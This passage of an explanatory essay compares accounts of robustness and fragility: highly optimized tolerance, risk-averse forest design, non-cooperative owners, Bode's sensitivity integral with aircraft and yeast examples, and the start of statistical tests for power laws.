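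A compressor replaces each symbol in a message with a string of binary digits. The reader must be able to tell where one string ends and the next begins, so no string may be the beginning of another. This makes short strings scarce. If "0" stands for a symbol, for example, no other string may begin with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. In general, a string of length l uses up a share 2^(−l) of the possible strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Here the protective resource is the share that a symbol's string uses up, and the loss is the string's length.

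With β = 0, the best share equals the probability. If four symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly those shares. A message then takes 1.75 digits per symbol on average, against 2 if every string has two digits. This data compressor is robust yet fragile in a mild way, because if the four symbols become equally common, it needs 2.25 digits per symbol while the two-digit code still needs 2.

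Data compression doesn't produce a power law, though, because string length grows only with the logarithm of rarity. A symbol that is 1,000 times rarer needs about ten more binary digits. In the forest, where β is 2, fires are 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. Doyle and Carlson found power laws for every β above 0, with a cumulative exponent of 1/β. They argued that β is the dimension of whatever the barriers divide, which gives exponents of 1 for web files and 1/2 for forest fires, and they reported that these values fit the data closely.

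Under highly optimized tolerance, the distribution of event sizes should have a steeper tail in systems with fewer dimensions, whereas at a critical point the power law is steeper in systems with more dimensions. This difference is useful because it doesn't depend on the exact exponents.

According to Doyle and Carlson, wrong estimates do the most damage when they understate the probability of a rare category of event, because the least probable categories get the least resource. The resulting loss can reach about the size of the largest event. Existing resources may also do nothing to stop some kinds of disturbance, such as new viruses or invasive species.

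### Where the power law changes or breaks down

The probability-loss-resource model gives a cumulative exponent of 1/2 for forests, while the continuous derivation gave 1.5. When the size threshold rises tenfold, fires above it become about 32 times rarer with an exponent of 1.5, but only about 3 times rarer with 1/2. With an exponent of 1/2, the average loss is also finite only because the size of the forest limits it.

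Both calculations start from the same optimum, in which the hazard falls as the 1.5 power of event size, but they add up the large events differently. In the continuous forest with Gaussian sparks, each tenfold range of patch sizes covers the same area. The probability-loss-resource model, as Doyle and Carlson apply it to data, spaces its categories evenly by size, so there are ten times as many categories between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100 and 1,000. The extra categories make large events more common and lower the exponent by exactly 1.

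Manning and colleagues worked out when each version applies, using a third model that contains both. It is a line with a fixed number of cuts, and sparks become exponentially rarer along it. A spark destroys the whole segment between two cuts. For a slightly simplified cost, which has the same optimum as the average loss at both extremes, each segment determines the length of the next:

next length = e^(length) − 1

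Lengths here are in units of the distance over which the hazard falls by a factor of e (about 2.7).

With many cuts, the segments are short and grow slowly. A segment of length 0.1 is followed by segments of 0.105 and 0.111. The sizes rise almost smoothly, as in the continuous forest, and the cumulative exponent approaches 2, the continuous theory's value for a line. With few cuts, the segments soon become enormous. A segment of length 1 is followed by segments of 1.7, 4.6 and 96, and the next would be about 5 × 10⁴¹ long. The exponent approaches 1, which matches Doyle and Carlson's value. So a single optimized system can follow one power law for its small events and a flatter one for its large events. That would be strange at a critical point, where the same law should hold at every scale.

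The losses of a single system in this sparse regime don't strictly follow a power law, though. Only a few large losses are possible, each far bigger than the last. Manning and colleagues got a smooth tail only by combining many lines with slightly different lengths and cuts. They suggest that real records of fires or web files are similar mixtures, drawn from many places or long periods. If so, the exponent of 1/β describes a collection of systems, and the manager of one forest cannot use it to estimate the odds of a large fire there. The probability-loss-resource model has the same problem. A simulation with an exponential hazard on a line gave a cumulative exponent of 2 rather than 1.

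Manning and colleagues knew of no data that clearly followed the dense version, which has a steeper tail. They thought this was partly because few people record small failures and nobody bothers to optimize when protection is plentiful.

The most basic limit of this view is that it can fail when protection takes few resources. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle claim that a highly structured interior and robust yet fragile behaviour are "inevitably intertwined and mutually reinforcing". Their own model forest is a counterexample if it is large enough. A firebreak one cell wide takes up 1/N of an N-by-N grid, a share that shrinks as the grid grows. On a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells, leaving every hundredth row and column empty removes about 2% of the trees. A fire then burns at most about 0.01% of the cells, wherever the spark lands. This forest has almost perfect yield,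 is not particularly fragile to changed hazards, and can be designed without forecasting where sparks will land.

Manning and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the model, because a real firebreak is more than a gap in the trees. Roads, for example, cost a good deal to build and maintain. When the model includes a separate cost for barriers, the trade-off returns.

Cheaper protection would still reduce the losses. In Newman and colleagues' formula for a forest, the size of every patch is proportional to the 2/3 power of the cost of firebreaks. If firebreaks became 1,000 times cheaper, every patch in the best design would shrink to a hundredth of its size, and so would the largest fire. The tail would have the same exponent as before, and the design would still depend on its forecast.

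## The view that the tail depends on what is optimized: risk-averse design

Cheaper protection does not change the tail's exponent, but a different goal can. Newman and colleagues argued that maximizing average yield is a poor goal even with a perfect forecast and barriers that never leak, because the heavy tail still leaves a real chance of a ruinous fire.

"Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion" compares the problem to gambling. Suppose a bettor wins 60% of the time and each win pays as much as she staked. If she stakes everything, her average wealth grows by 20% a round, the highest possible rate. But one loss ruins her, and she has about one chance in 27,000 of lasting 20 rounds. If she stakes a fifth of her money each time, it typically grows by only 2% a round, but she never goes broke. In the same way, constrained optimization with limited deviations (COLD) gives up some average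 yield to avoid ruin.

### The forest with firebreaks, solved exactly

The COLD forest builds on an exact solution of the HOT forest. Let the whole forest have an area of 1. A square patch of area s has sides of length √s and shares each firebreak with a neighbour, so its share of the firebreaks takes up 2b√s of land, where b is the width of a firebreak. Spread over the patch, that is 2b/√s per unit of area. At a place with hazard p, the designer therefore loses on average

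p·s + 2b/√s

A larger patch loses more trees when a spark hits it but needs less firebreak per tree. The sum of the expected fire loss and the firebreak cost per tree is smallest when the patch size is s = (b/p)^(2/3).

In d dimensions the same steps give s = (b/p)^(d/(d+1)), which is the relation between hazard and event size from the previous section. For an exponential hazard on a line or a Gaussian hazard on a plane, it again gives a power law, with a cumulative exponent of 1 + 1/d. Simulations on a line of 10,000 cells agreed with the predicted exponent of 2. The theory also predicts that the number of patches grows as the square root of the line's length, and the measured power was 0.47 ± 0.03.

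In two dimensions, the firebreaks in this solution take up exactly twice as much land as the average fire burns, so they account for two thirds of the land the designer loses.

### A designer who fears large losses

In place of the average yield, Newman and colleagues maximized the average of a utility function from economics:

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

Here s is the share of the forest that burns, and α measures the designer's attitude to risk. (In the previous section, α was the power in the cost of an event.) With α = 1, the utility is the share left standing, and the result is the HOT forest. With α below 1, each additional loss lowers utility by more than the one before. As α approaches 0, the utility behaves like a logarithm, and a bettor with that utility would stake a fifth of her money in the example above. With α below 0, utility falls without limit as the loss approaches the whole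 forest.

On a plane, the best patch sizes now satisfy

p ∝ s^(−3/2) · (1 − s)^(1−α)

The first factor is the old power law, and the second reduces the frequency of large fires. For a Gaussian hazard, the chance of a fire of size s or larger is proportional to the same expression. The table gives the second factor, which is the chance of a fire of size s or larger relative to the chance in a HOT forest with the same frequency of small fires.

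| Share of the forest burnt | α = 1 (HOT) | α = −3 | α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 10% or more | 1 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 50% or more | 1 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

In this formula, the chance of losing the whole forest is zero for any α below 1. When α is below 0, fires that burn nearly the whole forest also become vanishingly rare.

The thinning of the tail depends on the share of the forest that burns, so it matters only for fires that are large relative to everything the designer owns. If a state owned fifty such forests and counted its losses as a share of them all, losing one entire forest would be a 2% loss. The best design for the state would then hardly differ from the HOT design, but people who live beside one of those forests would want a different one.

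Newman and colleagues' conclusion that HOT needs a risk-neutral designer to produce a power law seems too strong. A designer who minimizes the average of the squared loss is also risk-averse by their definition, and the formula from the previous section still gives a power law. For a forest, the cumulative exponent rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so fires above a size threshold become about 316 times rarer when the threshold rises tenfold, compared with 32 times for HOT. Some kinds of risk aversion therefore cut off the tail, while others only make it steeper.

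In both cases a heavy tail remains in the designer's own measure of harm. Manning and colleagues wrote in their response to the COLD paper that other cost functions give power laws in cost, which need not be power laws in event size. With squared losses, the cost has a cumulative exponent of 1.25, so the costliest 1% of fires account for about 40% of the total cost, compared with 22% for a risk-neutral designer. Newman and colleagues found the same pattern for their utility function, whose tail has a cumulative exponent of 1.33 at α = −3 and 1.2 at α = −5. A designer who is more averse to large fires gets fewer of them, but those that remain account for a larger share of the harm as she measures it.

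### What the aversion costs

Newman and colleagues measured the yield lost to risk aversion on a 128-by-128 forest with Gaussian sparks. The average yield was 0.904 for HOT, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. They judged the trade worthwhile because the designer avoids total loss and gives up at most a few percent of the yield.

The drop in yield from risk aversion looks larger as a share of what the HOT forest loses to fires and firebreaks. That loss rises from 9.6% of the grid to 11.2% at α = −5, an increase of a sixth. The smaller drop in yield, from 0.904 to 0.900, is only about 66 trees. It is less certain than the drop at α = −5 because the simulations planted trees one at a time, which doesn't guarantee the best arrangement.

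Mild risk aversion should generally raise the average loss only slightly. At the HOT design, which has the lowest average loss, the last unit of resource reduces the average by the same amount everywhere. Shifting a small amount of resources toward the largest loss therefore barely changes the average, but it reduces that largest loss right away. Further shifts raise the average more.

In the four-region example from the previous section, disturbances strike the regions in the ratio 100 : 25 : 4 : 1, and a region with a share r of the resource loses 1/r. To minimize the average squared loss, the designer makes the shares proportional to the cube roots of the probabilities instead of the square roots. The losses are then 2.19, 3.47, 6.40 and 10.15. The table compares this design with others, including one that minimizes the ordinary average loss but assumes that one strike in ten lands at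 random.

| What the designer minimizes | Loss in region 1 | Loss in region 4 | Average, forecast right | Average, all regions equally likely | Average, barrier between 1 and 4 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (HOT) | 1.8 | 18 | 2.49 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| Average loss, one strike in ten at random | 2.0 | 9.5 | 2.58 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Average squared loss | 2.2 | 10.2 | 2.63 | 5.55 | 10.5 |
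| Average cubed loss | 2.5 | 7.8 | 2.80 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Largest loss (equal shares) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.1 |

Minimizing the average squared loss, rather than the average loss, raises the average loss by 5% and cuts the worst loss by 44%. Minimizing the average cubed loss raises the average loss by another 7% and cuts the worst loss by a further 23%. Dividing resources equally cuts the worst loss by about another half, but raises the average loss by 43%.

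Newman and colleagues warned in a note that risk aversion could worsen average performance more in other models, including the resource-allocation models of Doyle and Carlson and forests with expensive firebreaks. The results for the four regions support the warning about resource allocation. If the loss is 1/r², as in a forest, minimizing the average squared loss raises the average loss by 13% but lowers the worst loss by 56%.

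The second warning follows from the size of the patches. On a 128-by-128 grid with evenly spread sparks, the exact solution gives about 25 patches, each covering 4% of the forest. Almost any utility function is nearly linear over losses that small, so a risk-averse designer has little to change. Expensive firebreaks lead to larger patches, and the designer then has to give up more to shrink them.

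In some systems the conflict may be hard to avoid. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied networks with linear dynamics, in which each node responds in proportion to its inputs. They found analytical and numerical evidence that a large network cannot be both as robust as possible to changes in its connections and as efficient as possible at tasks such as responding to outside signals.

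### Safety margins

Engineers have an older remedy for uncertainty, the safety margin. *Margins in design* (Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) defines a margin as the difference between the minimum a design needs to work and its actual capability. A bridge that must hold 10 tonnes but can hold 15 has a margin of 5 tonnes. Stopping short of the peak yield, the common practice that Carlson and Doyle described, is a remedy of this kind. They accepted that the extra robustness comes "at some cost in yield" but didn't estimate how much yield is lost. In their example, the forest that stopped short of the peak also had fewer large fires.

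Risk-averse design redistributes existing protection, while a margin adds more. In the four regions, extra resource divided in the HOT proportions reduces every loss by the same factor, so the designer would need 77% more resource to bring the worst loss down from 18 to 10.2. Dividing the original resource in cube-root proportions achieves the same worst loss but raises the average loss by 5%. Adding 5% more resource would then return the average to the HOT level and reduce the worst loss to 9.6. At least in this example, a designer who is mainly worried about the largest loss should change the proportions before adding a margin.

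### When the forecast is wrong or incomplete

Newman and colleagues also conjectured, but did not test, that COLD designs would cope better with flaws and with changes in where sparks land. The largest patches are smaller, so less burns when two patches merge through a gap in a firebreak or when a spark lands in an unexpected place.

The conjecture holds in the four regions. If all regions become equally likely, the squared-loss design loses 5.55 on average and the HOT design loses 8.1. If the barrier between regions 1 and 4 fails, the losses are 10.5 and 16.4. The squared-loss design has the lower average loss when more than about 5% of strikes land at random. Few real forecasts are likely to be that accurate, so protection against forecast errors may be a better argument for risk-averse design than the dislike of large losses. Both motives also lead to nearly the same design. A designer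 who doesn't mind large losses, but assumes that one strike in ten lands at random, gets almost the same losses as one who minimizes squared loss.

Risk aversion doesn't help with a hazard that is missing from the forecast. Both HOT and COLD weight each loss by its probability, so if the forecast gives a region no chance of a strike, its loss contributes nothing even when squared or cubed, and the region gets no protection. In the model forest, as the expected hazard at a place approaches zero, the best patch size there approaches the whole forest for every value of α. The result that a COLD forest never burns completely therefore depends on the forecast giving every place some chance of a spark.

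Equal shares don't solve this problem either, because the designer still needs a list of regions to divide the resource among. The designer has to set some resource aside for whatever is not on the list. In the four-region example, a reserve of 10% raises every other loss by 11%. If the reserve works against the unlisted hazard, the loss from that hazard is 10 instead of unlimited. But the reserve may not work; for example, extra firebreaks do nothing against an invasive beetle.

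### Many owners

Newman and colleagues expected risk-averse people to prefer COLD designs. They thought blind evolution might simply maximize yield, though selection over long periods might favour designs that survive rare events. All these cases assume that a single process shapes the whole system, but the Internet and the power grid have many owners, each looking after a part.

In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a 128-by-128 forest into equal square plots, each with a different owner. The number of owners ranged from 1, which is the HOT case, to 16,384, with one cell each. Each owner maximized the expected number of surviving trees on her own plot alone, minus a cost for each tree planted. Lightning was most likely in one corner. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no owner can gain by replanting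 while the others don't. They started from bare ground and let the owners take turns replanting until further rounds made no appreciable difference, which approximates an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee one.

Each owner ignores the harm her trees do by carrying fire to her neighbours, so the forest should lose value as the number of owners grows. Suppose the forest is a line of 10,000 cells, lightning is equally likely to strike any cell, and planting a tree costs half of what a surviving tree is worth. A single owner would leave a gap after about every 70 trees. If each cell has its own owner, stable arrangements have unbroken rows of 2,500 to 5,000 trees. The best of these arrangements is worth about half as much as the single owner's forest, and the worst is worth nothing because the risk of fire cancels the profit on every tree.

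On the square grid, when planting was free, the total yield fell only slightly as long as there were fewer than 256 owners, especially if lightning was not too concentrated in the corner. With 4,096 owners, the yield was close to zero. Planting costs made the decline less steep because they discouraged owners from filling every cell.

The yield held up because owners protected themselves. A single owner puts nearly all the firebreaks in the corner where lightning is common and fills the rest with trees. When the forest has several owners, those far from the corner can't rely on the corner's owner to stop fires, so they leave strips of bare ground on their own plots. Neighbours also built shared firebreaks without being told to cooperate. The forest therefore had fewer trees as the number of owners rose to 1,024, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

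With 4,096 owners, each plot is only two cells wide, so one bare cell takes up a quarter of it. Only owners near the corner still found it worthwhile to leave a cell bare. When each owner has one cell, leaving it empty earns her nothing, so if planting is free she always does at least as well by planting. Everyone plants, or all but one, and any spark that hits a tree burns the whole forest.

Dividing the forest among 16 to 1,024 owners also made it less fragile. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning to random places and recalculated the value of the same forests, the divided forests lost much less of their value than the single owner's forest did. Their firebreaks were spread almost evenly over the grid, with little relation to the original lightning, so moving the lightning made less difference. With 16 to about 256 owners, the forest kept most of the HOT yield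 and was much less fragile than the HOT design, even though no owner was averse to risk or doubted the forecast.

Large fires became more common, however, and the size that one fire in ten exceeds grew steadily with the number of owners. With few owners the distribution of fire sizes was still close to a power law, but with many it curved away from one, unlike the distributions in both HOT and self-organized criticality. Newman and colleagues conjectured that smaller large fires and better resistance to changed hazards occur together, because both result from smaller patches. In the divided forest, resistance improved while the large fires grew. A designer who wants both a thinner tail and better resistance to changed hazards has to check each, because one is not evidence of the other.

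Vorobeychik and colleagues also tried a fine on planting, which should make owners consider the risk they impose on others. When each cell had its own owner, a small fine helped a lot, but raising it further helped little. With 4 to 64 owners, fines did not help and sometimes lowered the total value. No fine fully restored the single owner's result. The fine is the same everywhere, while the harm done by an extra tree depends on which patches it connects.

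## The view that fragility can be moved but not removed: limits from feedback control

In the designs discussed so far, a larger budget for protection would reduce the losses. But under fairly general conditions, a feedback controller that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others, however much its designer spends on it.

### How a loop shrinks one disturbance and amplifies another

Feedback means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to correct it. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, explain why engineered and evolved systems both rely on it. Components that are powerful but imprecise, or precise but weak, are fairly easy to build, while components that are both powerful and precise are very hard to build. Feedback combines the two easier kinds into a system that is both powerful and precise.

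Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by about 100,000, but this gain can drift by a factor of two. The designer subtracts one hundredth of the output from the input. The overall gain is then 99.90, and if the amplifier loses half its gain, the overall gain falls only to 99.80. If the feedback wire breaks, however, the overall gain jumps to about 100,000.

Engineers describe the benefit with the sensitivity function S, which is the size of a disturbance in the output with feedback, divided by its size without feedback. If L is the loop gain, the factor by which a signal grows on one trip around the loop, then

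S = 1 / (1 + L)

In the amplifier L is 1,000, so a steady disturbance shrinks about a thousandfold.

Fluctuating disturbances are harder to suppress because every sensor and actuator lags. The lag hardly matters when the fluctuation is slow, but when it is faster, the correction can arrive half a cycle late, after the disturbance has reversed, and add to it. S therefore depends on the frequency ω of the disturbance. The loop shrinks the disturbance at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1.

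Csete and Doyle illustrate this with a loop in which an actuator accumulates corrections over time and a sensor responds with a lag. Their equations give the following results for three actuator gains, with frequencies in radians per unit of time.

| Actuator gain | Factor for a slow disturbance (frequency 0.01) | Largest factor at any frequency | Frequency of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
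| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.47 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.35 | 0.32 |

Raising the gain a hundredfold suppresses the slow disturbance about 75 times better but more than triples the worst amplification. After a sudden change, the highest-gain loop responds fastest but overshoots and oscillates before settling.

### Bode's integral

In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, found an exact relation between the two effects. If the system is stable without feedback, then

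∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from 0 to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the loop shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place makes it rise in another. If the system would run away without feedback, the total is positive:

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles)

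An unstable pole is the rate at which a deviation grows when nothing corrects it. A deviation that grows as e^(6t) adds 6π, or about 19, to the area. (If the deviation also oscillates as it grows, only its growth rate counts.)

For the relation to hold, the loop must be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and its properties must not change over time. It must have one measured output and one control input, though engineers have extended the result to loops with more. It must also be stable once the feedback is connected, and its gain must fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. A loop whose only lag is an actuator that accumulates corrections fails this last condition and does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. But any real device adds further lag, which makes the condition hold.

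Suppose the designer of a stable system wants to cut disturbances tenfold at every frequency up to 10 radians per second (rad/s), or about 1.6 cycles per second. This reduction has an area of 10 × ln 10, or about 23, and the loop must amplify disturbances by the same area at higher frequencies. If the designer spreads that amplification evenly over the next 90 rad/s, disturbances there grow by a factor of 1.29. If the designer confines it to 5 rad/s, they grow by a factor of 100. An unstable pole at 6 rad/s would raise the amplification area to 42 and the two factors to 1.59 and about 4,300.

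Although the frequency range is infinite, a designer cannot make the amplification negligible by spreading the area thinly across it. Stein (2003), in an article based on a lecture he gave to control engineers in 1989, explained why. To keep the amplification slight over a wide range, the designer has to control the loop gain precisely throughout that range. But sensors, computers, actuators and bending structures all become unpredictable above some frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth. Above it, a designer can only make sure that the loop gain dies away, so nearly all the area has to fit below it. Stein called the area "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

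In digital loops the frequency range is already finite, because a computer that samples at fixed intervals cannot represent frequencies above half its sampling rate. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, found that the unstable poles again determine the total of the sensitivity integral in this case.

### Short sticks and unstable aircraft

Stein's simplest example is balancing a stick on a hand. The stick has an unstable pole p = √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity and l is the stick's length, so short sticks fall faster. If the area under ln |S| is spread evenly below the available bandwidth Ω, the smallest possible peak of |S| is e^(πp/Ω). Stein put a human's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second, which makes the smallest peak 2.2 for a stick of 1 metre, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At a peak of 12, an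 error of less than 10% in the loop gain can make the stick fall, and people can't control their hands that precisely.

The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed the same problem. Its designers made it unstable on purpose, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down against the lift. At some speeds its unstable pole was 6 rad/s, about that of a stick 30 centimetres long. Stein took the available bandwidth as 40 rad/s and calculated a minimum peak of about 1.75. Military rules required the loop to tolerate an extra lag of 45 degrees (an eighth of a cycle), but the best idealized loop he could find tolerated only 35. Several design teams failed to meet the rules, and the aircraft flew with an exemption. Stein thought a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown them early on that they could not meet the requirement.

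NASA engineer Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked Stein's reasoning against detailed models of the X-29. For one flight condition, he computed the area under ln|S| for three versions of the loop: a basic one, one with sensor and filter lags added, and one with an extra compensator to offset those lags. The area was 9.5872 each time, which is π times the unstable pole, although the curves had different shapes. The available bandwidth was about 25, 16 and 40 rad/s respectively, so it depended on the control law as well as the hardware. For the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, an estimate from the hardware alone overstated robustness. Grauer concluded that the quick calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise to design with. Although the total area is known exactly, the resulting loss of robustness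 depends on the available bandwidth, which engineers can estimate only roughly before they have a design.

### Oscillation in yeast

The aircraft's designers accepted instability in exchange for efficiency. Living cells face a similar tradeoff in glycolysis, which breaks down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Glycolysis uses some ATP in its early steps before making more in later ones. In *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) asked why levels of ATP and related chemicals sometimes oscillate in yeast, a question biologists had studied since the 1960s.

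The model has only two variables, the levels of ATP and of the intermediate chemicals. An early reaction uses q units of ATP to make one unit of intermediates, and a later reaction turns that unit into q + 1 units of ATP. Real cells use two ATP molecules and make four, which corresponds to q = 1. The main feedback is that high ATP slows the early reaction, with strength h. The later reaction has a rate k, which rises with the amount or efficiency of its enzymes, and ATP can slow this reaction too, with strength g. The cell's demand for ATP is the disturbance.

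If demand rises by a share δ and stays there, ATP settles lower by a share of about

δ / (h − a)

where a is the strength with which ATP, as an ingredient, speeds up the early reaction. Stronger feedback therefore keeps ATP steadier. But the steady state is stable only if

0 < h − a < (k + g(1 + q)) / q

At the upper limit of feedback strength, ATP levels begin to oscillate and do not stop. When ATP runs low, the feedback speeds up the early reaction, which at first worsens the shortage by using more ATP before the later reaction returns any. If the feedback is too strong, the cell overreacts to both shortages and surpluses.

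To escape this limit, the cell has to use resources to make more enzymes (a larger k) or more complicated ones (a larger g). The table gives the limits for q = 1 and a = 1. The limits in the last column apply to any linear controller, however complex, that acts on the early reaction in response to ATP.

| Rate k | Second feedback g | Feedback h at which oscillation starts | Limit on how small the ATP drop can be after a 10% rise in demand | Smallest possible peak of \|S\| |
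|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 10% | 2.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 3.3% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 2.0% | 1.37 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 1.7% | 1.30 |

No cell can reach both limits in the same row at once, because the peak of |S| grows without bound as h approaches the value at which oscillation starts.

The last column follows from the same mathematics as Bode's integral. For a process that consumes its product before making more, the integral gains a weight that is small at frequencies well above k/q. Amplification at those frequencies adds little to the total, so the cell must amplify disturbances at frequencies not far above the ones it suppresses. The chemistry limits the cell much as the available bandwidth limits an aircraft.

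In this account, oscillation is a side effect of a cell keeping its ATP steady with few enzymes. It has no purpose of its own and is not a historical accident. In an earlier conference paper, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle mention that others had suggested that oscillation saves energy or claimed that it is a "frozen accident" of evolution. In the paper's model, the instability disappears if q is 0, but a cell has to use some ATP to prepare glucose for the later reactions.

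The researchers also ran an experiment designed to bring out the fragility. They grew yeast in ethanol, starved it briefly and then switched it abruptly to glucose without oxygen. Measurements confirmed that yeast grown in ethanol had less of the enzymes for the intermediate reactions, which should lower k. After the switch, some of these cells fluctuated before settling, with a period close to the 36 seconds seen in dense suspensions of yeast. Cells grown in glucose did not fluctuate. No isolated cell kept oscillating under any condition tested.

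This fits the model but is a weak test of it. Growing yeast in ethanol or starving it changes much more in the cell than one reaction rate, and the model predicted only that fluctuations would be more likely. Chandra and colleagues say that the model has limited quantitative predictive power. The mathematical bound is much better established than the claim that it explains why yeast oscillates.

### Whether fragility is conserved

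Csete and Doyle define fragility as log|S| and call Bode's integral a law of "conservation of fragility". The conserved quantity is an area over frequencies, not an expected loss, so the theorem does not imply that every gain in safety brings an equal loss somewhere else.

The difference can be large, because the integral weights all frequencies equally, while real disturbances are stronger at some frequencies than at others. The loop that cuts disturbances tenfold up to 10 rad/s and amplifies them by a factor of 1.29 from there to 100 rad/s removes about 97% of their total variance if 99% of it lies below 10 rad/s and the rest in the amplified range. If the variance is spread evenly from 0 to 100 rad/s, the same loop increases it by 50%. The loop reduces the total variance if more than about 40% of it lies below 10 rad/s. Csete and Doyle accordingly advise designers to put the fragility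 where uncertainties are relatively small.

The claim that fragility can be moved but not removed is close to literally true for disturbances spread evenly across frequencies. Suppose the system is stable without feedback, and feedback shrinks or amplifies disturbances only below some frequency. Bode's integral then sets the average of ln|S| over that range to zero, so the average of |S|² is at least 1. No linear loop of this kind can therefore reduce the total variance of disturbances that are equally strong at every frequency in the range, and any loop that shrinks them at some frequencies increases the total.

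This resembles HOT, where the designer also gains only when the hazard is uneven. But the trade-off in HOT comes from limited resources, whereas better components in a feedback loop only spread the amplification over a wider range of frequencies. If faster hardware raised the available bandwidth in the example from 100 to 1,000 rad/s, the amplification would fall from 1.29 to 1.02. No finite bandwidth would bring it to 1, because the area stays at 23. In practice this may not matter much, since 2% amplification is harmless in most systems.

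Extra information can also loosen the limit. Bode's integral applies to a controller that reacts to the output it measures, but a controller that detects a disturbance before it arrives can start correcting early. Chandra and colleagues give vision and hearing as examples, along with daily biological rhythms, which anticipate regular changes such as night and day.

Bode's integral also does not explain heavy tails. A linear loop with normally distributed disturbances produces normally distributed outputs, with a larger or smaller spread. The integral can explain why a well-regulated system is sensitive to particular disturbances, but not why the sizes of fires or blackouts range over many orders of magnitude. Explaining that range requires something else, such as barriers that fail or components that reach their limits.

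Component limits can make a controlled system much more fragile than the linear theory suggests. Actuators can move only so far and so fast, so feedback can stabilize an unstable system only against disturbances up to some size. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, the aircraft followed small commands, though it overshot by about 100%. At larger commands the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and at slightly larger ones the aircraft diverged completely. Press reports attributed the 1989 crash of a prototype Saab Gripen fighter to a similar cause, although the official investigation was unfinished when Stein gave his lecture.

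### Networks and layers

Bode's integral in its basic form covers a single loop. For networks, Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a different kind of bound. They measured robustness by r, the size of the smallest change in the connections that makes the network unstable, and responsiveness by how strongly the nodes react to signals that enter at certain "driver" nodes. If connections have the same strength in both directions, then

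responsiveness ≤ (number of drivers / number of nodes) × 1/(2r)

With 10 drivers among 1,000 nodes, a responsiveness of 1 requires r to be 0.005 or less. If the network grows to 10,000 nodes with the same 10 drivers, it must become ten times as fragile to stay as responsive. The bound has an extra term and is looser for networks with one-way or unequal connections. The same pattern appeared in a simulated line of 100 cars behind a leader, where responsiveness and fragility both rose with speed.

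This is a ceiling, not a conservation law, since a network can be both fragile and unresponsive. The designer can raise the ceiling by adding drivers. The trade-off also arises only when the network needs to be responsive. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that the measure of responsiveness also measures how much the network amplifies random noise. For a network that should hold a steady state, such as a line of cars at constant speed, low responsiveness is an advantage and goes together with robustness. The result holds only for linear networks and for nonlinear ones close to equilibrium.

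Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, warn against calling a whole system robust or fragile. They call a property of a system robust if it does not change under a specified set of disturbances. Bode's integral concerns only how much disturbances of each frequency affect one measured output, so it does not limit robustness to a broken part or a design error.

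Alderson and Doyle argue that most of the complexity in advanced technology and organisms lies in layers of control that provide robustness, rather than in the basic function. Csete and Doyle's example is a Boeing 777, which has about 150,000 subsystem modules. With nearly all of them removed, the plane would have roughly the same lift, weight and cruising speed in a wind tunnel but could not cope with real flight. Extra layers can also loosen the limits on a single loop. In the glycolysis model, adding the second feedback lowered the smallest possible peak from 1.55 to 1.37 but required a more complicated enzyme.

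But each layer can also fail, and the system comes to depend on it. The death of one cell does not harm a large animal, but the failure of one cell's control system can lead to cancer. Redundant controllers help only if they fail for different reasons. Shortly after the first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket, a software error crashed the backup flight computer and, moments later, the main one. The error was in code left over from the Ariane 4 that the rocket did not need at that stage of the flight.

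## Whether data on fires, blackouts and the Internet can tell the accounts apart

Bode's integral is a theorem, so records of past disasters cannot disprove it, and it does not predict how large those disasters should be. Self-organized criticality and HOT both predict heavy tails, and supporters of each have used the same records as evidence, especially records of wildfires. For a time, a power law alone seemed enough to decide in favor of self-organized criticality. Ricotta et al. (2001) reported that researchers generally regarded robust power laws in fire sizes as its "most striking signature".

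### Testing for a power law

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how little a straight line on logarithmic axes proves. They drew 100 numbers from a power law, 100 from a log-normal and 100 from an exponential distribution, whose tail is not heavy at all. All three samples looked roughly straight. They proposed a stricter procedure:

1. Choose a threshold x_min and ignore all smaller events, because most real records follow a power law only in the tail, if at all. Estimate the cumulative exponent from the n remaining sizes as a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min).
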